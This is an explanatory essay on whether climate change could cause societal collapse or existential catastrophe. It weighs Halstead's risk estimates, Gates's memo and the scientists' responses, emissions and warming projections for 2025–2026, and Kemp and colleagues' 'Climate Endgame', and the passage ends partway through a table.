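To assess the effect on societies, Halstead relies on economic models and the growth they assume. The estimated cost of 4 °C of warming is around 5% of global output in models that add up the damage sector by sector, and nearer 25% in some that extrapolate from past weather. Either loss would be small compared with the several-hundred-per-cent rise in average income he expects by 2100. He also expects people to have more food on average than today, even at 4 °C.

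Halstead sees dangers that these models leave out. Models give a 1 to 5% chance that 4 °C of warming would shut down the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards, and he suspects that the true chance is higher. A shutdown would probably weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa. Some models suggest that changes in clouds could add 8 °C within years or decades if carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million. Halstead finds it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die, but struggles to describe a realistic path to that concentration.

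The premise that people will cope is weakest in the countries where coping matters most. Halstead concedes that many low- and middle-income countries have essentially never had sustained growth in living standards, and that climate change may leave a significant fraction of them poorer than today. Average living standards can rise several-fold while some states fail. Those failures would not amount to a collapse of civilization, but the argument depends on them staying local.

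### How a conflict model gives 1 in 100,000

Halstead estimates direct and indirect existential risk separately. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, he reports several models of direct extinction and says he could not easily get any of them above 1 in 100,000 over all time. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a calculation that multiplies a 1 in 500,000 chance that people ever burn all the recoverable fuel by a 1 in 6 chance that doing so would cause more than 9.6 °C of warming, which gives 1 in 3 million.

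Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is also about 1 in 100,000, with most of that risk coming from war between major powers. He starts with the odds that particular rivals will fight, using August 2022 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. He then considers how much climate change would raise those odds, mostly by damaging farming, which can cause civil conflict that draws in other countries.

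| Rivals | Forecast | Halstead's view of climate's influence |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 16% chance of war before 2035 | Negligible beside Taiwan and the shift in relative power |
| United States and Russia | 25% chance of war before 2050 | Hard to see any |
| India and China | 20% chance of war before 2035 | Weak, mainly through unrest in India |
| India and Pakistan | 61% chance of a conflict killing at least 100 people by 2050 | The most plausible case, since about 40% of workers in each country farm |

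Finally, Halstead estimates how much each war would add to the chance of an existential catastrophe, using figures from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of existential risk over the next century to AI, 3 to engineered pandemics and 0.1 to nuclear war.

The result is tiny because climate change has the most influence on the wars that contribute least to Ord's risk estimates. A war between India and Pakistan could go nuclear, but Ord thinks nuclear war is unlikely to end humanity's prospects. The United States and China lead in AI and biotechnology, where Ord sees most of the danger, and Halstead finds almost no way for climate change to push them into war.

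The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Halstead's. If climate change adds one percentage point to the chance of a war, and that war would add 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, the extra risk is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If both inputs were ten times larger, the extra risk would be 1 in 1,000, which happens to be the level Halstead struggles to exceed.

Nobody can measure any of these inputs well. Halstead warns that the model may give false precision and says there is essentially no literature on many of them. He defends it as a way to show where people disagree, which seems fair. The larger problem is how others use the result. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a probability of existential catastrophe, which excludes any collapse that the survivors recover from, so nobody should quote it as the chance of collapse.

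Some critics object that Halstead's causal chains are too simple, because climate change could disturb many connected systems at once. He has replied that if damage on that scale could set off a fatal cascade, so could antibiotic resistance or bad monetary policy, and a world that fragile would be unlikely to have reached its present level of technology. The reply has some force, but the tightly connected global economy is only a few decades old, so a 5% risk of collapse per century would probably not have caused one yet.

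### Readers' objections

The LessWrong post endorses Halstead's conclusion and accuses leading Democrats of "outrageous hyperbole" for calling climate change an existential threat. Several readers agreed that extinction was very unlikely but objected to the size of the numbers.

One reader accepted that the existential risk was below 1%, since climate models would otherwise show a noticeable chance of extinction-level outcomes. But this reader would not go below 0.1%, because the models' assumptions may fail in extreme conditions, and thought Halstead's figures implied an unjustifiably low chance of runaway warming, under 0.001%. Another reader replied that extinction would require the climate to change faster than any group of people could adapt, and that even 10,000 survivors in a few enclaves might recover. The second reader was 99.9 to 99.99% confident, and most of the remaining doubt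 concerned a sudden release of methane frozen under the sea. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether a 0.01% risk should be called existential.

The objection about overconfidence is sound but limited. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the climate models are badly wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, that alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, about thirty times the calculated risk of 1 in 3 million. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued more generally in 2010 that when a calculation gives a very small probability, the chance that the calculation is mistaken usually matters more.

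A third reader complained that Halstead's report relied on some outdated or widely rejected papers, but named none of them, so the charge is hard to assess. The same reader made a better point, that most research on climate damage looks at plausible outcomes rather than worst cases. Scientists may not agree that extreme damage is likely, but that does not mean they agree it is unlikely.

Another commenter dismissed extinction but thought that crop failures and high food prices could kill up to 600 million people over several decades. That is not far below the 800 million deaths that Kemp and colleagues set as their lower threshold for catastrophe, so a reader can agree with Halstead about extinction and still take something close to global catastrophe seriously.

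### What has changed since 2022

Halstead expected climate policy to keep strengthening. He cited the Inflation Reduction Act, which the US Senate passed while he was writing, and called it the most significant climate legislation in American history. In July 2025 Congress cut the act back, ending its tax credits for electric cars that September and those for new wind and solar farms years early.

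The expected warming barely changed. In November 2025 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather put it at about 2.6 °C under current policies, though he warned that the American administration was trying to undo those policies (Covering Climate Now, *The Bill Gates Memo*, 2025). This suggests that Halstead's estimate does not depend on any one country's laws. But a current-policy figure assumes that governments will not weaken their policies, and the world's largest economy has now weakened its own.

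Halstead argued that water was a weak cause of war, partly because the commission that manages the Indus river between India and Pakistan had survived earlier wars. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that established the commission, and the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes in May. Climate change did not cause the fighting, but India suspended an agreement that Halstead had expected to survive a crisis, and did so in the region where he thought the climate mattered most.

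### Gates's memo and the scientists' answers

In October 2025, shortly before the United Nations climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates made much the same argument to a far larger audience in *Three tough truths about climate*. He rejected what he called the "doomsday view" that climate change will decimate civilization within decades. He expects 2 to 3 °C of warming by 2100 and says people will still be able to live and thrive in most places.

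Gates's evidence on emissions is a lower forecast, and the projected reductions have yet to happen. He writes that the IEA once expected the world to emit 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2040, and ten years later had lowered that forecast to 30 billion. He credits the disappearance of the "Green Premium", the extra cost of a clean product over a dirty one, in solar, wind, storage and electric vehicles.

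Gates cites a finding by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab that the economic growth expected in poor countries would cut projected climate deaths by more than half. He concludes that "development is adaptation" and wants donors to compare climate projects with vaccines, which can save a life for a little over $1,000. The finding gives good support to the fourth premise, on coping, if the growth happens, but up to half of the projected deaths would remain.

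The climate scientists who answered Gates at the Covering Climate Now event objected mostly to how he had framed the question. Katharine Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper predicting human extinction this century, so Gates was refuting a claim that scientists do not make. She compared climate change to a hole in every bucket, since it makes hunger, poverty and disease harder to reduce. Daniel Swain argued that 2.5 to 3 °C of warming would be a catastrophe for rich countries as well as poor ones. Seas would be feet higher, and unprecedented floods and droughts would be common.

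Hausfather agreed that the outlook had improved from about 4 °C, but said that high climate sensitivity could still bring warming close to that, and he described emissions cuts as insurance. He added that clean technology has progressed because of government support, so nobody can count on further progress without it. He also disputed that clean energy spending competes with aid, because most of the roughly $2 trillion the world spends on clean energy each year goes to middle-income countries and would not otherwise buy vaccines.

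Gates and his critics partly addressed different claims. He first denied that climate change will decimate civilization, then said it "will not lead to humanity's demise", which is much easier to defend. The panel responded to the second claim. Collapse falls between the two in severity. It is not a straw man, because Kemp and colleagues published a scientific case for studying it, but none of the four scientists on the panel predicted it either.

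The geographer Mike Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, agreed with Gates and called climate change a real but relative risk, "not existential". President Trump presented the memo as an admission that climate change was a hoax, although Gates calls climate change a very important problem and is putting more of his own money into clean energy. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, Wagner called the memo "less blueprint than Rorschach test", because anyone could quote the parts they liked.

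### Ranking climate change among global risks

People who study threats to all of humanity have used estimates like Halstead's to decide what to work on. The best-known list is in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Halstead's estimate for climate change is a hundred times lower than Ord's, and he ranks it below AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

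The estimates are judgments, and Ord says any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would not change his ranking of climate change below AI and engineered pandemics. Neither would the LessWrong objection, since raising Halstead's figure to 1 in 1,000 still leaves the risk from climate change at least thirty times smaller. A stronger criticism is that Halstead's standards are inconsistent. He asks for a well-specified path from warming to catastrophe, but accepts pooled forecasts and expert surveys as evidence about AI and engineered viruses, where nobody has a track record either.

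Halstead's ranking also depends on neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort already goes into a problem, because an extra researcher or dollar should achieve more where there are few already. He estimates that society spends about $1 trillion on climate change, including $10 billion a year from philanthropists, and far less on the other risks. A serious problem can therefore rank low on his list, and he would like governments to spend more on climate change too. The ranking can also change as attention shifts. Governments take AI risk much more seriously now than they did in 2022, which weakens his argument from neglectedness but doesn't affect his view of how dangerous AI is.

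The ranking is less well supported if the concern is mass death or collapse, with or without recovery. Halstead cites a forecast of about a 7% chance that synthetic biology kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and about a 0.7% chance that it kills more than 95%. He gives no matching figures for climate change alongside these, so in his summary he compares the two risks as existential catastrophes but not as causes of a billion deaths.

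## The case that the change is too slow to prevent large harms

Critics of the optimists mostly accept that clean energy has become cheap and that the highest emissions path is implausible. They object that emissions have roughly levelled off when they need to fall fast, and that the warming now expected would do great damage. Neither objection implies that civilization will collapse. The critics rely mainly on yearly reports from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the IEA and Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, and these reports contain no forecast of collapse.

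Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) uses the harshest language of the three, calling the consequences of 2.7 °C of warming "catastrophic and unbearable". Its list of recent disasters includes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026. Halstead expects the same 2.7 °C but is far less alarmed. They disagree partly about what 2.7 °C would do to people and partly about what to compare it with. Halstead compares it with the 4 °C or more that once seemed likely, while Climate Action Tracker compares it with the Paris Agreement's goal of 1.5 °C.

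### Adding clean energy and replacing fossil energy

A country can build solar farms every year and still burn as much coal as before, if its people use the new electricity on top of the old. The Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, separates the two cases:

emissions = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (emissions ÷ energy)

The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except emissions. For small changes, the yearly growth rates of the four factors roughly add up to the growth rate of emissions. The Energy Transitions Commission gives figures for 2025: the world economy grew by 3.1%, energy supply by 1.3% and emissions by 0.4%. With population growth of about 0.8%, they break down as follows:

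| Factor | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Population | +0.8% |
| Income per person | +2.3% |
| Energy per unit of income | −1.7% |
| Emissions per unit of energy | −0.9% |
| Total emissions | +0.4% |

Clean energy works mainly by lowering the last factor, emissions per unit of energy, but that factor can fall without clean energy replacing any fossil energy. If a country uses 100 units of fossil energy and adds 10 units of solar power without cutting its fossil energy use, its emissions per unit of energy fall by 9%, but its energy use rises by 10%, so its total emissions stay the same.

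By the same identity, if the other three factors kept changing as they did in 2025, emissions per unit of energy would have to fall by about 7% a year for total emissions to fall by 6% a year. In 2025, emissions per unit of energy fell by 0.9%.

Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in the world's electricity in 2025. But clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in total energy demand, because most cars, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel directly. Fossil fuels met much of the remaining growth.

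### Emissions in 2025 and 2026

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, adds up the world's carbon dioxide emissions every year. Its preliminary estimate is that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes (Global Carbon Budget, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions could still increase slightly.

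Total emissions will nevertheless reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025, because emissions from cleared and burning land are rising. A strong El Niño has dried out south-east Asia, where people have started large peat fires. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen to about 42.6 billion tonnes. The record is weak evidence of a lasting rise, since land-use emissions swing from year to year and are hard to measure. Over the past decade they averaged 21% less than in the decade before.

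Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP estimates emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.16 billion less than in 2024. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) points out that the drop came from uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, while fossil carbon dioxide emissions kept rising.

The evidence for a slowdown is stronger over a longer period. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. But even constant emissions would keep adding to warming.

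In the 2026 figures, emissions from oil fall by 1.9% and from gas by 0.3%, while emissions from coal rise by 0.6%. Fossil emissions fall by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States and 1.5% in the European Union. In India they rise by 4.4%, faster than their average of 3.5% a year over the past decade.

### How researchers arrived at "two thirds"

A paper in *Nature Climate Change*, led by Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia and released alongside the Global Carbon Project's figures, concludes that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. That is a share of the added emissions, not of all emissions or energy.

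科技日报's *《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示：2026年全球二氧化碳排放量将暂时下降* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that economic growth and changes in energy use would add 2.59 billion tonnes to annual emissions between 2025 and 2028. On current trends, the solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles added over those years would prevent nearly two thirds of that increase (1.64 billion tonnes).

Critics point to the remaining 0.95 billion tonnes. Spread over three years, that is emissions growth of about 0.8% a year, the same as the average rate from 2019 to 2025. If countries speed up deployment, the researchers expect the three technologies to offset about 2 billion tonnes, close to 80% of the increase, but emissions would still rise by about 0.5% a year. To stop the rise with no change in demand, the world would need to add clean technology about 1.6 times as fast as it does now.

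The result depends on an estimate of what people would have burned otherwise, which nobody can observe. The researchers credit solar and wind with avoiding 4.1 billion tonnes in 2025. *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025* (Aris, 2026) reports that solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity that year and wind 8.4%. Together that is roughly 5,500 terawatt-hours, so the estimate implies that each megawatt-hour avoided about three quarters of a tonne. A gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about 0.9, so the estimate assumes that wind and solar mostly replace coal power.

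That is reasonable for China, where half of the avoided emissions occur. It is less certain for a household in Pakistan that buys panels and runs a fan it could not previously afford. The household is better off, but its panels have not replaced another source of power. If such cases are common, the true share is below two thirds.

Other estimates of avoided emissions differ because they include more sources. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025, which is about what all low-carbon power, including old dams and reactors, would avoid. They also found that emissions from power stations fell by 0.9% even as total fossil emissions rose by 0.7%. The world used 3% more electricity that year, so clean power replaced some fossil fuel in electricity generation.

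### Where current policies lead

UNEP, Climate Action Tracker and the IEA all expect warming well above the Paris goals, though their figures differ by up to 0.4 °C:

| Organisation | What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Keep current policies | 2.8 °C |
| UNEP | Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker | Keep current policies | 2.7 °C (2.2–3.4) |
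| Climate Action Tracker | Meet every announced target, including net zero | 1.9 °C |
| IEA | Follow today's course | At least 2.4 °C |

Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports UNEP's figures. The IEA's figure comes from Carbon Brief's *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (2026), which covers the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

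Much of the difference comes from which policies each organisation counts. The IEA runs one scenario with only the policies already in law, and another that adds plans governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The second gives the lower figure, "at least 2.4 °C", which assumes governments follow through on those plans.

UNEP usually reports the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, while the IEA and Climate Action Tracker report a middle estimate, which warming is equally likely to exceed or stay below. The same emissions therefore give a slightly higher warming figure in UNEP's reports. UNEP also uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

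Climate Action Tracker describes climate action as having stalled for five years. Its projection of warming by 2100 under current policies was 2.6 °C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7 °C. Most of the increase comes from updated data rather than new decisions, but the projection has not fallen even though the world installed more than three times as much solar power in 2025 as in 2021. Climate Action Tracker attributes this to good and bad decisions cancelling out. It also expects temperatures to keep rising after 2100 under current policies, since emissions would not have reached net zero by then.

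### How fast emissions would have to fall

UNEP has given up on keeping warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. Its new benchmark is the lowest overshoot it considers achievable, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. To meet this benchmark, greenhouse gas emissions would have to be 18% below their 2025 level by 2030, 45% below by 2035 and 69% below by 2040, according to a UNEP summary reposted on the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If countries fully carried out their pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035.

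These percentages are easier to compare as yearly rates:

| Period | Cut needed each year | Cut each year under the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 3.9% | 1.0–1.7% |
| 2030–2035 | 7.7% | 1.3–1.6% |
| 2035–2040 | 10.8% | No comparable pledges |

Meeting the benchmark requires cutting emissions by nearly 6% a year over the decade to 2035, while the pledges would cut them by 1 to 2% a year. Fossil emissions fell by roughly 5% in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy to slow the pandemic, and rebounded the next year. Meeting the benchmark would take a larger fall every year for ten years, in a growing economy.

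The required rate rises because every year of delay leaves less time for the same total cut. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that five more years at today's emissions would add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. Those five years of emissions come to about 210 billion tonnes, which also gives about 0.1 °C under the straight-line formula.

This gap is partly due to the ambitious target. UNEP puts the gap between the pledges and its 1.5 °C path at 16 billion tonnes in 2035, if poorer countries receive the foreign money that some pledges depend on. The gap to a path that keeps warming below 2 °C is only 6 billion tonnes. That path still needs emissions to fall by about 3% a year, roughly twice what governments have promised and far more than they have achieved.

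### Steel, cement, flying and farming

The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity could remove about 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mostly in power generation and road transport. The other 40% comes from aviation, shipping, heavy industry and farming, where clean options cost more or barely exist on a commercial scale.

Cheap solar power helps these industries less because their emissions do not come only from a need for energy:

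- Steelmakers use coal as a chemical. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and in a blast furnace the carbon in the coal pulls the oxygen away and leaves as carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can do the same job, but clean hydrogen is expensive.
- Cement makers heat limestone until it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide. More than half of the industry's emissions come from the rock itself and would continue in a kiln that ran on solar power.
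- Airlines need light fuel. A kilogram of jet fuel holds around forty times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, which rules out long flights on batteries.
- Farmers raise cattle and flood rice fields, which release methane, and spread fertiliser, which releases nitrous oxide. No power plant is involved.

The Energy Transitions Commission says the world has largely failed to address coal use, methane, deforestation and the slow growth of carbon removal. Climate Action Tracker reports that methane emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023, but they need to fall by 17 to 33% over the decade.

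Steel, cement and farming explain less of the slow progress before 2035 than critics sometimes suggest. UNEP's benchmark for 2035 requires a cut of about 26 billion tonnes. The power plants, cars and lorries that electrification could replace emit about 35 billion tonnes, or 60 per cent of today's emissions, so replacing three quarters of them within ten years could in principle deliver the whole cut. After that, steel, cement and farming become the main obstacle to net zero.

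### Machines that last for decades

Replacing those plants and vehicles takes time because companies and households already own them. A coal plant can run for forty years or more, and many of Asia's are less than twenty years old. Coal power emits roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even without new plants, running the existing ones at today's rate for another 25 years would emit 250 billion tonnes and add about 0.11 °C of warming.

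A new solar farm can also undercut a new coal plant more easily than an old one. The owner of the old plant has already paid for it, so the solar electricity has to cost less than just the coal and wages needed to run it. In many regions most new power plants are already clean, and the Energy Transitions Commission considers closing the old ones the next big challenge, above all in Asia.

Cars show the same lag. The Commission expects electric models to make up 27% of the world's car sales in 2026, but about nine in ten of the 1.4 billion cars on the road still have only a combustion engine.

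New demand can also keep old plants open. LSE's *Has the clean energy transition stalled* reports that data centres get about 56% of their energy from fossil fuels, and that power companies are delaying coal closures and building gas turbines to supply AI. The same article forecasts that renewables will meet half to two thirds of the growth in data centre demand, and that AI will speed up electrification in the long run. But a gas turbine built this year will probably still be running in the 2050s.

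### Have old fuels ever gone away?

Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science and technology, argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that the world kept using more wood, coal and oil even as new energy sources spread. He rejects the familiar account in which coal replaced wood, oil replaced coal, and clean energy will now replace oil. People burned about eight times as much coal in 2024 as in 1900, and they burn more wood today than they did then.

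Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that energy sources depend on one another. British coal mines needed so much timber to hold up their tunnels that by about 1900 they used more wood than Britain had burned as fuel in the 1750s. The oil industry needed steel for its pipes, tankers and cars, and steelmakers needed coal. On this view, being good technologies is not enough for solar panels and wind turbines to replace fossil fuels, and they will increase demand for steel, cement and roads, which depend on fossil fuels.

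In *Renewables Have Won*, the economist Jaccard (2020) describes how falling oil prices can slow the shift away from oil. As drivers switch to electric cars, demand for oil falls and producers with expensive wells shut down. The remaining oil is cheaper, which attracts other buyers. Jaccard thinks oil could fall below $20 a barrel if the world became serious about cutting emissions. He concludes that only carbon prices or regulations can complete the shift, and worries that politicians who hear that renewables have won will see no reason to pass unpopular laws.

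Jaccard also argued in 2020 that wind and solar were not cheaper than fossil fuels once storage was included. Batteries have since become cheaper, which has weakened that argument where power only needs to be stored overnight, but this doesn't affect his argument about oil prices.

Fressoz's history is a good reason not to assume that a growing energy source will reduce the use of older ones, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Coal and oil mostly did different jobs, whereas solar and coal plants sell the same electricity to the same grid. Past transitions also happened without any effort to use less of the old fuel. Jaccard notes that people moved from wood to coal and from horses to cars because the new option suited them better, not because governments set out to end the old one.

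Where governments have tried, fossil fuel use has sometimes fallen fast. Jaccard gives several examples:

| Place and sector | Fall in emissions | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| French electricity, 1980–1990 | 80% | 15% |
| Electricity in Ontario, Canada, 2004–2014 | 85% | 17% |
| Heating of Swedish buildings, 1985–2000 | 85% | 12% |

All of these are faster than UNEP's benchmark requires, but they are single sectors in rich places with capable governments, and France and Ontario relied heavily on nuclear power. They show that rapid replacement is possible, but not that the whole world, including India and Indonesia, will manage it at the same time.

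### American reversals and the Hormuz shock

Critics also doubt that governments will keep trying to cut emissions. Climate Action Tracker says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back climate policy "at a staggering level". It estimates that dropping the American pledge and net zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C to warming in 2100. That is a small effect for the world's largest economy, but other governments may follow the American example.

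American emissions rose by 3.2% in 2025, four times as fast as China's, according to Semafor's *Renewables had a record year* (2026). Policy does not explain all of the rise, because a cold winter and high gas prices also led power companies to burn more coal. The Global Carbon Project expects American emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026. The Energy Transitions Commission judges that the federal government has kept the American energy transition from accelerating but has not stopped it.

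Most of the small fall in fossil emissions in 2026 came from a drop in oil emissions caused by the war with Iran, not by climate policy. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass. The IEA calls the disruption the largest energy shock in history. Oil emissions fell in every major region, including by 4.6% in China.

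Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter, who led the Global Carbon Budget, warns that a cut driven partly by geopolitical shocks is not a lasting solution. People who drive less because petrol is expensive can drive more when it becomes cheap again, though those who buy an electric car will not go back to petrol for many years, if ever. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, believes the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification because countries that import oil now see it as a security risk.

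The evidence so far is mixed. The IEA changed its main scenarios little from the year before, though it added a case in which countries respond more strongly and oil and gas decline faster. Governments at the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026 failed to adopt a goal of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035. Semafor reports that analysts see China stockpiling fossil fuels as insurance. Energy security can also be an argument for coal, which China and India mine at home.

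### Has the turning point already come?

The best reply to the critics is that new technologies often look insignificant until shortly before they become dominant. A source that supplies 1% of electricity and doubles its share every three years supplies 8% after nine years and could supply most of it a decade later. UNEP, which does not play down climate risk, acknowledges that solar and wind have consistently outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

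Optimists can also answer the point about total energy demand. A petrol engine turns only about a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion and wastes the rest as heat, while an electric motor uses most of its electricity, so replacing petrol takes much less clean energy than the petrol contains. Measures that count all the fuel going into engines and power stations, such as the Energy Transitions Commission's 40%, therefore make clean energy look further behind than it is. The IEA's 2026 outlook is the first to focus strongly on "useful energy", the energy left after these losses.

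The IEA now thinks that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. Climate Action Tracker agrees that emissions could be about to peak and then decline much faster than it had expected. But Glen Peters of CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, argues that a one-year drop is a peak only if structural change drives it, and that the changes so far cannot lock in a peak. *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) describes the fall as a small reduction within an upward trend. Emissions have dipped before, most sharply in 2020, and then climbed to new records.

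A rough calculation shows what the dispute depends on. In the *Nature Climate Change* figures, rising demand adds about 0.86 billion tonnes a year, and each year's new solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles avoid about 0.55 billion. Suppose that demand keeps growing at that pace, while the amount of clean technology added each year grows at one of three rates:

| Yearly growth in clean additions | First year of steady decline | Fossil emissions in 2035 |
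|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.0 billion tonnes |
| 10% | 2031 | 37.7 billion tonnes |
| 20% | 2029 | 32.2 billion tonnes |

The IEA forecasts that solar generation will grow by about as much in 2027 as in 2026, which is close to the first row, though the agency has often underestimated solar growth. Demand growth matters just as much. If efficiency halved it, today's additions would make emissions fall immediately, by about 0.1 billion tonnes a year.

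An early peak in emissions is quite plausible, and critics who treat rising emissions as inevitable are overconfident. A fast decline is much harder to achieve. Even if clean energy additions grew by 20% every year, fossil emissions in 2035 would be only 16% below their 2026 level.

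## The case that collapse remains possible even at moderate warming

Under today's policies, the planet would probably warm by 2.4 to 2.8 °C by 2100. Some researchers argue that even this much warming could cause societies to collapse, because the outcome depends on how fragile societies are as well as on how hot the planet gets. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 article by Luke Kemp and ten co-authors, is the best-known statement of this view and sets out thresholds for global catastrophe. Kemp studied catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, and his co-authors include climate scientists, a health researcher and an archaeologist.

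They argue that scientists have neglected a tail risk, meaning a low-probability outcome whose harm is large enough to matter. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% included a dedicated discussion of extreme outcomes or wider crises such as famine, conflict and mass migration. They neither predict collapse nor estimate its probability.

### Degrees of disaster

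Kemp and colleagues proposed separate terms so that researchers would stop using "catastrophe" for everything from a severe flood to human extinction. They call the loss of 10% of humanity "global decimation" and the loss of 25% "global catastrophe." They define societal collapse as states failing or breaking apart, with a fairly rapid and lasting loss of wealth and identity, possibly followed by mass death.

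Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies runs up to 3.4 °C, so warming that extreme is quite possible on today's course. The Breakthrough Institute essay *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, from an American think tank that favours technological solutions, accuses climate advocates of moving the point of catastrophe from five degrees to three as forecasts improved. That criticism is fair where people lowered the threshold without new evidence, but Kemp and colleagues give reasons for choosing 3 °C, including the greater danger of self-amplifying changes and how little anyone knows about the effects of such warming.

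"Climate Endgame," a 2022 paper, gives four reasons to worry about catastrophe. Climate change played a part in the fall or transformation of earlier societies and in all five major mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain so many systems at once that they fail together, and it could leave people unable to recover from another catastrophe.

The argument from history is the weakest of these. The great extinctions generally involved much larger disruptions than 3 °C of warming, and Kemp and colleagues themselves urge care in applying lessons from societies without modern trade or transport.

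"Climate Endgame" expects most deaths to come from famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases spread by insects and ticks. It cites an estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the maize harvest in the main growing regions rises from 7% at 2 °C to 86% at 4 °C. The danger to harvests is therefore much smaller if warming stays moderate.

### How a limited shock could spread

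Moderate warming is unlikely to destroy a modern society directly. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, a review of the health literature, concludes that a heatwave is unlikely to cause collapse without social factors. The case for collapse therefore depends on risk cascades, in which one failure causes others.

A food cascade might start with drought in several exporting countries in the same season. Their governments ban grain exports to keep bread cheap at home, and importing countries face shortages. Riots bring down a weak government, people flee the fighting, and farmers in the war zone plant less the next year. Kemp and colleagues expect a breakdown to begin in one region and spread. They also warn that networks that depend on a few large suppliers are fragile, because the loss of one supplier affects all its customers.

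A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how strong the links would have to be. Suppose each unit of damage causes r further units through export bans, bankruptcies or fighting. If r is less than 1:

total damage = initial damage ÷ (1 − r)

| Knock-on damage per unit (r) | Total damage from an initial 2% loss of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 or more | Grows until something else stops it |

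Strong links can turn a modest loss into a very large one, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which Kemp and colleagues use as an example of failures that spread. The economist Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2009 that about $250 billion of losses on risky American mortgages would lead to some $4.7 trillion of lost world output, which corresponds to an r of about 0.95. Governments rescued the banks, and no major state came close to falling.

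Disruption from the 2020 pandemic and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also spread widely without running out of control. This suggests that r is normally below 1 for political breakdown, even when it is high for economic losses. These cases are weaker evidence about a hotter world, where the next shock could arrive before governments have paid off debts and refilled grain stores after the last one.

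### Two billion people in extreme heat

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues write that around two billion people could live in extreme heat by about 2070. They define extreme heat as an average annual temperature above 29 °C, counting nights and winters. About 30 million people live in such heat today, on 0.8% of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara.

The figure combines an emissions scenario called SSP3-7.0, which brings 2.8 °C of warming by about 2070, with a future of rapid population growth. SSP3-7.0 has higher emissions than any of the scenarios published in 2026. A fairer test uses SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario close to current policies. The IPCC's 2021 projections, with ranges that it considers at least 90% likely to contain the true value, are:

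| Period | SSP2-4.5 | SSP3-7.0 |
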